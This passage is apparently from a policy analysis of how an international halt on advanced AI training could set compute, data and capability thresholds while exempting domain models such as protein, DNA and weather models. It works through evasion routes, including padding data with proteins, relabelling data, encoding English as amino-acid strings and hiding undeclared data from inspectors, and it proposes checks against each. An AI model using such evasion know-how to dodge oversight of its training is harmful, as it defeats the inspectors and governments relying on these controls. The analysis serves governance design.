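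This does not mean that efficiency is now improving seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a developer simply uses more compute. In a forum comment on METR's analysis, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, a compute limit would have blocked part of the jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised the possibility that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen data to test on.

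A compute threshold that counts only pre-training can miss capability gains from later training. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar loss, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came after pre-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. A limit on pre-training compute alone would have treated the two models almost the same.

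### Capability that the count misses

Efficiency gains make a compute limit obsolete even if everyone obeys it in good faith. A developer may also choose techniques that add capability but little of the compute counted under the limit. Pistillo and Villalobos examined four such techniques under the EU's AI Act, a 2023 US executive order that is no longer in force, and a California bill that the governor vetoed. All three used compute to trigger reports, tests or other duties, so the fixes Pistillo and Villalobos suggest would need some adjustment to suit a ban.

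Fine-tuning is the most familiar gap. If a law counts each run separately, a developer can train one model below the limit and then train it further, again below the limit. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They derive the figure from the scaling curve of the language model Chinchilla, on which a 2% fall in loss is about the smallest that stands out from chance:

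0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

Such an improvement takes 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%. Routine fine-tuning, typically below 1%, would stay outside the count.

A percentage threshold suits a reporting rule better than a halt. For a model pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP, 15% is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, fifteen times the compute of an entire training run that Scher's draft would forbid. The draft avoids this problem by setting a fixed ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. Even that may not be strict enough, because Pistillo and Villalobos mention a method that greatly improved a language model using between 0.1% and 1% of its pre-training compute. For a 10^26 FLOP model, 0.1% is 10^23 FLOP, which is equal to the draft's ceiling.

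Model reuse, including distillation, is another gap in a compute threshold. The new run looks small because the developer used most of the compute earlier, to train the teacher model. Pistillo and Villalobos propose allowing for a saving of up to about tenfold, so a distilled model trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP could count as if it had used 2 × 10^24. In their examples the saving ranges from 60% to a factor of 50, so any single multiplier will be wrong for many models. The gap is wide under a halt that leaves today's models in use, since each of them can serve as a teacher. To apply the multiplier, inspectors would also have to know where the training data came from, which they cannot determine by inspecting the chips.

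Developers can also expand a finished model by adding parameters instead of training a new one from scratch. This saves an estimated 20% to 76% of the compute, so a fair count would multiply the compute used by between 1.25 and about 4. The remaining technique, heavy inference, uses extra compute each time the model answers. Using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount per answer can replace roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and programming, using even more can replace a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase.

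Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to take inference into account when they calculate thresholds. That is hard in a rule about training, because inference happens later and often on somebody else's machines. An inspector who approves a training run of 10^24 FLOP can't know whether a user will later use enough inference compute to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The expense limits how many people can do this at once, but a halt designed to address this danger would have to regulate the use of large clusters as well as training.

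### How large domain models have become

Whether a threshold catches harmless work depends on how much compute that work needs, and the evidence is much better for biology than for other fields. In a newer database of 1,196 biology models, Epoch AI found reported training compute ranging from 10^17 to around 10^24 FLOP, though only a small share of the models had any estimate. The largest biology-specific runs used about a hundred times less compute than frontier training.

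| Model | Field | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | Weather | At most 2 × 10^22 |
| OpenVLA | Robot control | At most 2 × 10^22, plus 8 × 10^22 for the language model inside it |
| GPT-3 | Text | 3 × 10^23 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 6 × 10^23 |
| ESM3 (largest version) | Proteins | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Evo 2 | DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Text | 4 × 10^24 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Text | 5 × 10^24 |

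A limit of 10^25 FLOP would leave every model in the table free to proceed, both domain and general-purpose. A limit of 10^24 would ban the domain models ESM3 and Evo 2 along with the general-purpose models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, while GPT-3 and xTrimoPGLM-100B would need approval. Evo 2's compute figure follows from its 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. It is more than half of DeepSeek-R1's, so a limit that banned DeepSeek-R1 but not Evo 2 would have to fall between two figures less than a factor of two apart. A limit of 10^23 would also ban xTrimoPGLM-100B. Epoch AI's earlier survey found more than a dozen biology models within a factor of ten of 10^23, a range that largely coincides with the band where Scher's draft requires approval.

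Weather forecasting has required much less compute. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a leading model of 2023, for about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips. At full speed, those chips could have performed about 2 × 10^22 operations in that time, so the actual number must be lower. A weather service training a similar model could therefore stay well below the ban's threshold, but it might need approval if inspectors counted chip capacity rather than actual operations. Larger weather models trained since then may have used more compute.

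Robotics raises a different difficulty because many robot models start from language models. OpenVLA, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements, was trained on 64 A100s for 14 days, using at most 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The language model inside it, Llama 2 7B, had already taken about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP to train. If the count includes that earlier training, the total is about 10^23 FLOP, and a robot model built on a larger language model could pass 10^24 before any robot training. Makers of self-driving cars rarely publish compute figures, so it is hard to say how much they would benefit from their carve-out in Scher's draft.

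Domain models could also reach the limits as they grow. In an earlier survey, Epoch AI found that the compute used to train biological sequence models had grown 8 to 10 times a year for six years. If the largest runs had kept growing at even the lower rate after xTrimoPGLM-100B, they would have passed 10^25 by the end of 2024. The largest runs in the newer database, which includes models from 2026, are still around 10^24. Epoch AI thinks that the supply and quality of data limit biology more than compute does. A halt at 10^24 would therefore probably restrict biologists less than the earlier trend suggested. It would also do little to prevent dangerous uses of biology models, which Epoch AI suspects depend on compute even less.

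### Lowering the limit

One response to the ageing problem is to lower the threshold as methods improve. Several laws already allow their thresholds to be changed. The European Commission can amend its figure without new legislation, and California's vetoed bill would have let a state agency reset the bill's threshold from 2027. The limits in Scher's draft are also adjustable. MIRI expects an agreement to take one or two years to come into force, so the initial limits might already need revision by then.

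Lowering the limit is the fix that would restrict domain work the most. If training efficiency triples each year, a ban that starts at 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years to stay equally strict, and would then forbid a new run the size of xTrimoPGLM-100B. After four years it would be at 1.2 × 10^22, in the range that a weather model like GraphCast may have used. If the supervision limit fell at the same rate, it would reach 1.2 × 10^20, which a single A100 can perform in less than a week. Domain developers would benefit from some of these efficiency gains and might need less compute for the same results. But better methods for selecting web pages don't help a protein model, and the treaty would lower the limit for everyone at the rate measured for text models.

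The hardware rules would have to tighten as well. Sixteen H100s running at full speed need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If training efficiency tripled each year, after three years they could do the equivalent training in 27 days. An unmonitored cluster that was nearly useless for forbidden training when the treaty began would then be quite practical for it.

An early draft of the Californian bill tried to avoid this by setting a performance threshold instead of a compute threshold. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it would have covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Such a limit would not become outdated, and it would exempt a large protein model, which could not pass a general benchmark. But a developer can be sure of a model's performance only after training it, so this approach loses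 the main advantage of a compute threshold, which can be applied before training.

Pachocki's proposal to use pretraining loss as a shared measure has a similar appeal. A protein model cannot predict computer code, so a limit based on loss over code would not restrict it at any size. The limit would also apply to language models regardless of how efficient they were. But Mowshowitz notes that scores differ between companies that tokenize text differently, which makes a common limit hard to enforce. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, adds that loss does not capture reinforcement learning at all. Lorica summarises Anthropic's worry that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and time to find better ways to train.

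### Freezing the methods

The approved-methods rule in Scher's draft is meant to slow efficiency gains, which MIRI prefers to repeatedly lowering the compute threshold to offset them. If the rule worked, 10^24 FLOP of training would produce roughly the same capability from year to year. Domain developers could then keep using as much compute as they were allowed at the start.

How well a list of approved algorithms would work depends on where efficiency gains come from. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. A list of approved algorithms would not have restricted the larger gain. MIRI says its agreement would also restrict improvements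 in data quality to some extent, but people curate text for many ordinary reasons, and a ban on doing it well would be hard to write and even harder to enforce. Multiplied together, the two gains come to about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year. The runs were small and the tests simple, but the results fit the view that progress is slower where compute is scarce.

### Counting everything

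The remaining option is to add up all the training that contributed to a model, as the EU already does. Its threshold refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, and a recital to the law counts fine-tuning and generating synthetic data as well as pre-training. A developer then gains nothing by splitting a run into pieces or moving effort into post-training.

Pistillo and Villalobos considered the same wording for the United States and preferred their 15% rule. A full count would include fine-tuning that makes a model safer, and regulators could not keep up. At the end of 2024, the website Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Llama. Tracking each model through every owner would also require records that most owners have never kept.

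Under a halt, full cumulative counting has a harsher effect on domain work. A hospital that spent 10^20 FLOP adapting Apertus, whose pre-training took 6.74 × 10^24, would have a model far above a 10^24 limit, although the hospital itself added very little compute. The same would happen to a robotics company that started from a large language model. Fine-tuning existing models is common in biology. Epoch AI found that 253 of the 1,196 biology models in its data were made this way, 58 of them from the ESM-2 family of protein models. The largest ESM-2 took more than 10^22 FLOP, so under a cumulative count even a light adaptation of it would need an inspector's approval.

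Scher's draft avoids this by starting a separate, lower count for changes to models that predate the agreement. The hospital's 10^20 FLOP would then fall far below the post-training ceiling. Anyone could use the same allowance to make an old general-purpose model slightly more capable, whether the new training data are medical records or computer code.

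## Can the training data or the type of output show that a model is general-purpose?

Drafters who want to treat training on medical records differently from training on computer code can't rely on the FLOP count alone. They also have to test the data or what the finished model can produce. Governments have little experience with either kind of test. One American rule depended on the make-up of the training data, and it lasted about fifteen months. The European Union has used a test based partly on output since 2025.

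### A lower threshold for biology

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers of powerful models to report to the federal government on their security and safety testing. Until the Commerce Department defined which models were covered, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA or proteins written as letters, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

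The order's general definition of a "dual-use foundation model" required training on "broad data" and at least tens of billions of parameters. A small model trained only on proteins would fail the size condition and probably the data condition. The separate biological threshold still covered large training runs on protein data, because a model can help someone make a biological weapon without being good at anything else.

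Epoch AI found a gap in the wording of the lower threshold. The language model Galactica-120B was trained with more than 10^23 operations, and its data included the biological databases UniProt and RefSeq, but the threshold probably would not have applied because most of the data was text.

A much larger model could have gone through the same gap. Epoch AI counts about 7 billion known protein sequences with an average length of 200 amino acids. At one token per amino acid, that makes:

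7 × 10^9 × 200 = 1.4 × 10^12 tokens

A language model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically uses around 10 trillion tokens. If these included all the known proteins, proteins would make up 14% of the data, and the developer would not have had to report the model. Proteins would be the majority only if the developer used less than 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Yet 14% of the compute is 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is fourteen times the biological threshold and more than twice the compute used to train xTrimoPGLM-100B. Epoch AI thinks that such a model might match or exceed smaller models trained on biology alone.

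The share also depends on what one counts. If the other 8.6 trillion tokens come from web pages of 1,000 tokens each, there are 8.6 billion pages and 7 billion proteins, so proteins are 45% of the items but only 14% of the tokens. A developer could also make each protein token cover three amino acids instead of one. This would reduce the protein tokens to about 470 billion, or 5% of the total, without removing any proteins.

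"Primarily" could mean the largest category instead of more than half, but then the result depends on how finely an official sorts the rest of the data. Proteins are a small minority beside 8.6 trillion tokens of "text", but they become by far the largest category if the official sorts that text into twenty subjects of 430 billion tokens each.

### When domain data earn an exemption

Under the executive order, models labeled as biological faced extra duties, so a developer near the line had a reason to add text to its protein data to avoid the label. A halt agreement would allow models with that label, so a developer who wanted to train a forbidden language model would have a reason to add enough protein data to qualify.

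Padding of this kind has a price, because the chips have to process the extra data. If a carve-out requires a share d of domain data, a developer with T tokens of text needs T / (1 − d) tokens in all. Hiding the 300 billion tokens behind GPT-3 would take the following:

| Required share of domain data | Total tokens | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 600 billion | 2× |
| 90% | 3 trillion | 10× |
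| 95% | 6 trillion | 20× |
| 99% | 30 trillion | 100× |

If padding made up 95% of the data, a run like GPT-3's would grow from about 3.2 × 10^23 to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI estimates that 10^24 FLOP costs a million dollars, so the padded run would cost about $6 million, which a serious violator could easily pay. The known proteins would run out at 1.4 trillion tokens, but the developer could repeat them or generate artificial ones, since padding doesn't have to be good data.

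Under a percentage limit on text, even an honest project could end up training a general-purpose model. If Evo 2's developers had added 490 billion tokens of ordinary text to its 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, the data would still have been 95% DNA but would have included more text than GPT-3 was trained on. A percentage is therefore the wrong kind of limit for a halt. A cap on the number of text tokens works better, because adding protein data doesn't increase the amount of text allowed. Some useful domain models do need a lot of text, such as the Nature Language Model, which designs molecules from written instructions. Their developers would have to apply for individual approval.

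Relabelling data is easier than padding it. If a carve-out covers "biological data" or "medical data", a developer can argue that the term includes every textbook and journal article in the field. A model trained on enough of these texts also learns to write and argue in English. The executive order's phrase was narrower, since an article about a protein is not a sequence. A carve-out should likewise define the data by form (sequences, sensor readings, scans) rather than by subject.

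A developer could also fake the form of the data, though with more effort. Protein sequences use one letter for each of the 20 common amino acids, so pairs of letters give 400 combinations, more than enough to encode every key on a keyboard. The developer could rewrite an English library as strings that look like protein sequences, train on them, and translate the finished model's output back. Inspectors could catch a crude attempt by comparing the strings with public databases. Newly sequenced proteins would also be missing from those databases, so inspectors would need statistical checks or the laboratory's records to distinguish them from disguised text.

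### What makes a data set "broad"?

California law includes the breadth of the training data in its definition of a "foundation model". The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) of September 2025 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Under the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a foundation model must be trained on "a broad data set", designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. It becomes a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out is the same figure as in the rescinded executive order.

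The act doesn't define "broad". This has probably made no difference so far, because the largest biology runs use around 10^24 FLOP, and any model trained with 10^26 is almost certainly a language model trained on much of the web. The definition would matter much more under a halt with a limit of 10^24. ESM3 and Evo 2 are both above that limit, and their developers would have a strong incentive to call their data narrow.

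An agreement could measure breadth by the share of training tokens that come from the largest field. Evo 2 would then count as narrow, and so would a model trained only on computer code. Classing the code model as narrow would be bad for a halt, because a model that writes excellent software can help build its successor.

Counting the subjects in a data set is also unreliable. The protein database UniProtKB covers proteins from humans, other animals, plants, fungi, bacteria and some viruses. An official could call that one subject or several thousand, and a developer would propose whichever number suited its application. The count also doesn't measure how much data there is on each subject, so adding a few pages on each of a hundred topics would make a protein data set look encyclopaedic.

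The presence of human language or code is easier to establish. xTrimoPGLM-100B's protein data contain neither, while Galactica's data contain a great deal. This measure also fits the concern about general-purpose models, because people can put almost any task into words. It catches some harmless work, including speech transcription and robots that follow written instructions, and nearly every scientific data set has a few English labels. But with a cap that leaves room for labels, it is the most usable of the three measures, because a developer would know before training whether it was near the limit, and an inspector would not have to decide what counts as a subject.

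SB 53 itself may move in this direction. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definition of a frontier model every year. It must consider how early and how simply a developer can tell whether the law applies, and whether outsiders can check the answer. Outsiders would struggle to check whether training data are "broad" while the data stay secret.

### What an inspector would need to see

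Inspectors could start with the records that existing disclosure rules require. EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on their training data, including its type, its origin and how they selected it, and the EU's AI Office can request this documentation, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Developers must also publish a summary of the training content, for which the Commission issued a template in July 2025, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. California separately requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their data online, according to CalMatters' record of SB 53.

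All of these documents are the developer's own account, and they mostly concern models that are about to reach the public or already have. An inspector enforcing a halt needs the data themselves, before the run starts. Reading 10 trillion tokens is out of the question for a person, but sampling goes a long way. If 5% of the records in a supposed DNA data set are ordinary text, a random sample of 100 records will miss all of it with a probability of:

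0.95^100 ≈ 0.006

That is 0.6%. If only 1% of the records are text, a sample of 500 gives nearly the same assurance. Software could also scan the whole set for plain English.

Confirming that the developer trains on the data it has shown is much harder. A developer can give the inspector an honest sample of one data set while its chips train on another. The inspector would also need the rules for splitting data into tokens, the proportions in which the developer mixes its sources, the number of passes over each, and the training code. The code matters because it can skip part of the declared data, or process the padding without letting the model learn from it. Skipped proteins use no compute, so padding with them would take far less compute than the table above implies.

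The FLOP count offers some help in checking the declared data. If the chips perform twice as many operations as the model's size and the declared data imply, the developer may have used undeclared data, although inefficient code could explain the difference. Inspectors could also take a saved copy of the model, repeat a short stretch of training on the declared data, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. Both checks require access to the machines and the model, and the data may include patients' records or a company's most valuable secrets. This would be hardest on developers of medical models, who are among those a carve-out is meant to help.

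Specialized training data can show that a model isn't general-purpose, but only until someone trains the model again on other data. In an example from Epoch AI's survey, developers made Llama-molinst-protein-7b by fine-tuning Meta's general language model, LLaMA-7B, on instructions about proteins. Someone could also do the reverse and train a biology model on English text.

For Evo 2, with its 40 billion parameters, the post-training allowance of 10^23 FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues would pay for:

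10^23 / (6 × 4 × 10^10) ≈ 4.2 × 10^11 tokens

That is 420 billion tokens of text, again more than GPT-3 was trained on. The result would probably be a mediocre language model, since training on DNA does little to help a model with English, and a developer could do about as well by spending the same compute on a new model. The danger is greater when the original data already contained some text, because the later training can build on it. Inspectors of a post-training run should therefore see the parent model's training data as well as the new data.

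SB 53 deals with only half of this problem. It counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward a model's total, but it has no clause on whether data added later counts toward the condition about a broad data set. Lawyers could argue over whether a protein model meets that condition once its developer has added text.

### The European test of output

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model mainly by what it can do. Under Article 3(63), such a model displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can become part of many kinds of downstream systems or applications. The definition mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data as a feature such models may have. It excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before placing them on the market. A halt has to apply before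 training, so it could not copy this exception.

The definition contains nothing a developer can measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) added an "indicative criterion". A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or audio, or can turn text into images or video. The Commission had considered it unworkable to list every ability a general-purpose model must have, and it wanted a test simple enough for small developers to check.

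The 10^23 FLOP figure comes from a recital, an explanatory passage in the law, that treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and train with self-supervision on a large amount of data. By the usual formula, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, which is a lot of data for so small a model. The Commission's working paper for consultation had suggested 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission explained that its smaller examples had come from academic groups and research non-profits, which it did not think the law should target. The Stack reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with enough compute to meet the 10^23 threshold, and 126 more that might meet it.

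The Commission gives language special treatment because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It holds that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities", where a modality is a type of input or output. It counts computer code as text and speech as audio. It regards image and video models as narrower but includes those that work from text, because they can produce almost any picture someone describes.

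For a halt, this part of the criterion has a practical advantage over a test of the data, because an inspector can often see from a model's design what it will be able to produce. A protein model may have an output vocabulary of little more than 20 amino-acid letters, and a weather model produces grids of numbers. Neither can write an essay, whatever its training data, unless someone disguises the text as amino-acid letters or numbers, or changes the model afterwards.

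A test based on the type of output can miss a broad model whose output is narrow. OpenVLA outputs robot arm movements, but it contains the language model Llama 2 7B. An agent that produced only mouse clicks and keystrokes would not "generate language" in the ordinary sense either, though it could type a program. A treaty would have to cover outputs that a person or a simple tool can turn into text, and apply to the models inside a system as well as to the system's final output.

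Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if it "exceptionally" lacks significant generality or can't do a wide range of tasks, and one that fails it can still count as general-purpose if it is general and competent enough. Although the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

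### Eight models at 10^24 FLOP

The Commission gives a series of examples, nearly all of them hypothetical models trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. One trained on a broad range of internet text is probably general-purpose. Eight others fall outside the definition if they can do only what their developers trained them to do.

| What the developer trained the model to do | Meets the criterion, in the Commission's view? | Reason it is outside |
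|---|---|---|
| Play chess or video games | No | Wrong type of output, and narrow |
| Model weather or physical systems | No | Wrong type of output, and narrow |
| Transcribe speech | Yes, it generates text | Narrow |
| Read text aloud | Yes, it generates speech | Narrow |
| Sharpen images | Yes, it generates images | Narrow |
| Fill in damaged images | Yes, it generates images | Narrow |
| Make music from prompts and lyrics | Yes, sung lyrics are speech | Narrow |
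| Make sound effects | Yes, it generates poor speech | Narrow |

The type of output gives the right answer for only the top two examples. It gives the wrong answer for the other six, and the Commission corrects it by asking what the model can competently do. The transcription model, for example, produces text on every subject that people talk about, so its output looks just like a chatbot's. But it can only repeat what somebody has said.

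In Europe, a developer that wrongly assumes its model is general-purpose only prepares some unnecessary documents. Under a halt, the transcription company would need the answer before training, when there is no finished model to test. Inspectors could examine the design and the data instead, and a data set containing only recordings and matching transcripts might satisfy them. But they would still have to ask whether a model that had learned so much about which words follow which could do more than transcribe after some post-training.

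The two image examples also contain a mistake. The criterion refers to turning text into images, but a model that sharpens photographs starts from a photograph. Under a strict reading, such a model does not meet the criterion, although the Commission treats it as if it did. This makes no difference in the guidelines because the model is not classed as general-purpose either way. In a treaty, the same imprecision would determine whether a camera company had to stop work and apply for an exemption.

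The Commission's rule on later changes is much too permissive for a halt. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-R1, a third is about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, thirteen times the post-training ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The Commission expects few modifications to reach its limit for now. The rule also doesn't distinguish between kinds of new data, so a large batch of web text counts the same as an equally large batch of X-ray images.

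### Do protein models generate language?

People who work on biosecurity have criticized the guidelines. In *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, Hopkins (2025) objects that the guidelines seem to leave out the models that could do the most biological harm. Hopkins thinks a chatbot might help more people to attempt an attack, while a powerful biological model might make an attack far deadlier. The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", so those duties don't apply to a model that isn't general-purpose, however dangerous it is.

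Hopkins's example is the largest version of the protein model ESM3, and there are two proposed ways to classify it as general-purpose. The Commission could declare protein sequences a language, since the guidelines do not specify human language and ESM3 processes and generates amino acid sequences much as a chatbot does words. Or the Commission could use its override and find that ESM3 is general within biology, because it stores knowledge about proteins and reasons across their sequence, structure and function. Hopkins adds that biological models combine well, so one can design a viral genome and another can predict how harmful it would be.

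In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) concluded from the legal texts that ESM3 is outside the current rules. They found some support for including it. All versions have more than a billion parameters, and the annex that guides decisions on systemic risk mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. But the Commission's reasons for singling out language, such as its use for communicating, apply only to human language, and the Commission's example of an excluded model for "physical systems" comes close to describing ESM3.

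The second reading is more convincing. The Commission chose language because people can use it to ask for almost anything. They can't do that with amino acid sequences, so the Commission's reason doesn't apply to proteins, even if we call them a language.

Reinterpreting "language" might not cover the version of ESM3 that worries Qureshi and colleagues most, the smallest one, which anyone can download. They give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, but that figure belongs to the largest version. For the smallest, with 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they report, the formula gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, well under the 10^23 threshold. The Commission would have to use its override to cover this version, however it interpreted "language".

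Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies. The Commission could designate ESM3 under the existing law by interpreting "generality" more broadly, or it could revise the guidelines to cover models that perform many distinct tasks within one field. Legislators could amend the act so that a model can pose a systemic risk without being general-purpose. The EU could also use other laws, such as its export controls. Qureshi and colleagues favour designating ESM3 and then issuing new guidelines, but they also cite 2025 work by Peppin and colleagues, who thought current biological tools were unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

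The Commission does not appear to have answered the complaint in public. Its FAQ describes the criterion as "not an absolute rule", which leaves the override open, but Hopkins fears that deciding on one model at a time would be uneven and would miss models that nobody brings forward. The definition had not changed by the summer of 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's late-July update, still gives 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, images or audio. The amendments to the AI Act that it lists include a delay to the rules for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that make fake nude images, but none changes the definition of a general-purpose model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break the rules for general-purpose models.

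In a halt aimed at superintelligence, by contrast, drafters want to exempt ESM3 and its successors, but both of Hopkins's fixes would cover them. If proteins count as a language, a ban on large language-generating models is also a ban on large protein models. A test of generality within a single field would cover any domain model that is useful for more than one thing. A treaty that borrows the European wording should therefore specify human language and computer code. If governments also want to restrict dangerous biology, they can copy the executive order and give biological models their own threshold, with no exemption that depends on whether text or proteins make up most of the data.

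## Can capability tests decide which training is covered?

The European Commission corrects its output test by checking what a model can do competently. A halt agreement could start with that check instead of relying on proxies such as FLOP and training data. People who want a halt fear what future models will be able to do, and they care about these proxies only as evidence of that.

A capability test could correct both errors of a compute threshold. Training the DNA model Evo 2 took more than twice the FLOP that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows, but the model can't write a program or plan a project, so a test of general ability wouldn't cover it. The same test would cover a small model that was unusually capable. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre,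 compared fifteen language models on a common scale of ability. A model with 14 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scored 4.13, while Llama 3.1, with 405 billion, scored 3.73, so a rule based on size would have ranked them in the wrong order.

A capability limit would not have to be lowered as training becomes more efficient, unlike a compute limit, which could cover more domain-specific models each time it was lowered.

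### Knowing too late

MIRI would have preferred to limit capabilities but chose a FLOP limit instead, because a developer can only be sure what a model can do after training it. By then, a dangerous model would already exist, and people might be unable to contain it.

A capability limit is also easy to break by accident. A developer could follow every other rule, finish a training run and find that the resulting model is illegal. The treaty would then have to specify who may hold the model, whether the developer must delete it, and how inspectors can be sure that nobody kept a copy.

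How much a late test result matters depends on the purpose of the halt. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, and even one superintelligent model could be too many. But it notes that others might want to hold AI at its present level, for instance because they worry about jobs. A model slightly above that level would probably do limited damage before its owner withdrew it, so people with that aim could accept a late result.

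### Testing unfinished models

Inspectors can get some of the answer earlier by testing checkpoints, as the draft by Scher and colleagues allows in supervised runs.

If inspectors tested ten evenly spaced checkpoints in a run of 10^24 FLOP, the model would receive another 10^23 FLOP of training between tests, as much as the draft's whole allowance for post-training. That training would take 73 days on 16 H100 chips, which gives inspectors plenty of time, but less than 18 hours on 1,600 chips. Software can ask a model thousands of questions in 18 hours, but experts would barely have time to probe it for dangerous skills, so the chips would have to stand idle while they worked.

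A good result at a checkpoint proves that the model already has an ability, but a poor result is much less conclusive. Partway through pre-training, a model has not learned to follow instructions, and it may fail questions that the finished version will answer easily. Inspectors could give each checkpoint some brief post-training before they test it. The drawback is that this would produce a more capable model, though it would happen in a monitored facility.

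Checkpoint tests therefore can't stop a training run from crossing the capability threshold, but they can limit how far past it the run goes and how many people handle the model before anyone notices. How well they do this depends on how much capability a model can gain between tests, which nobody can predict with certainty.

### Forecasting from smaller runs

Developers already use scaling laws to predict the loss of a large training run from small ones. MIRI points out that before a treaty could rely on such predictions, somebody would have to link loss to benchmark scores, and then show that the benchmark reflects what the model can do in real use. The predictions also fail when algorithms or data quality change.

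Burden and colleagues report scores that show how far off a forecast can be when a model has learned from a much stronger one. Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters scored 1.61 and 2.35, so a forecaster who drew a curve through those points would expect about 1.9 from a model with 1.5 billion. A DeepSeek-distilled model of that size scored 2.85, higher than the 11-billion-parameter Llama.

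MIRI thinks solid predictions of a model's abilities may become possible during a halt if research on algorithms and data has effectively stopped. A few years into the agreement, negotiators could then replace some FLOP limits with limits based on predicted abilities, but they would still need another rule when the agreement takes effect.

Burden and colleagues also describe a program that predicts which new questions a model will get right. Given one question the model can answer and one it can't, the program typically gives the first a better chance at least 85% of the time. This could save inspectors a lot of testing. But the program learns from the model's earlier answers, so it can't predict the abilities of a model that hasn't been trained yet.

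### Banning the abilities that come before

A treaty can also forbid abilities well short of the one people fear, as the Sanders-Casar bill does with its "precursor" traits. Scher and colleagues want their halt to take effect before anyone builds a system that could automate AI research, because such a system could speed up the path to superintelligence. If the limit is set low enough, a developer who exceeds it by accident will have made a model that people can still control.

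Because tests reveal an ability late, the gap between the forbidden precursor and the feared ability has to be larger than the most that one training run could add, plus whatever users later get out of the model with better tools. Nobody knows how to measure that gap for superintelligence.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It also lists several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that could produce a pandemic pathogen and another that could carry out all AI research without people. A ban that applied only once AI reached human-level results in every area might miss both.

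Current models may already have some precursor capabilities. MIRI notes that AI companies have begun to say they can't rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. A ban on that ability could cover models now in use, while a threshold set high enough to exclude them would leave a smaller safety margin.

### Measuring generality

A halt on general-purpose training needs a test of breadth as well as depth. The "Levels of AGI" framework by Morris and colleagues, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises, defines depth as performance on particular tasks and breadth as the range of tasks. Aguirre's criterion also separates generality from intelligence. The usual way to measure both is to score a model in many fields and apply a rule to the full set of scores.

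Hendrycks and colleagues took their fields from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the basis of most modern human intelligence tests. They give ten abilities 10% each, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, vision and speed, and define AGI as a total of 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but GPT-5's profile was very uneven, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. The total doesn't show this unevenness, so they recommend publishing the profile alongside it.

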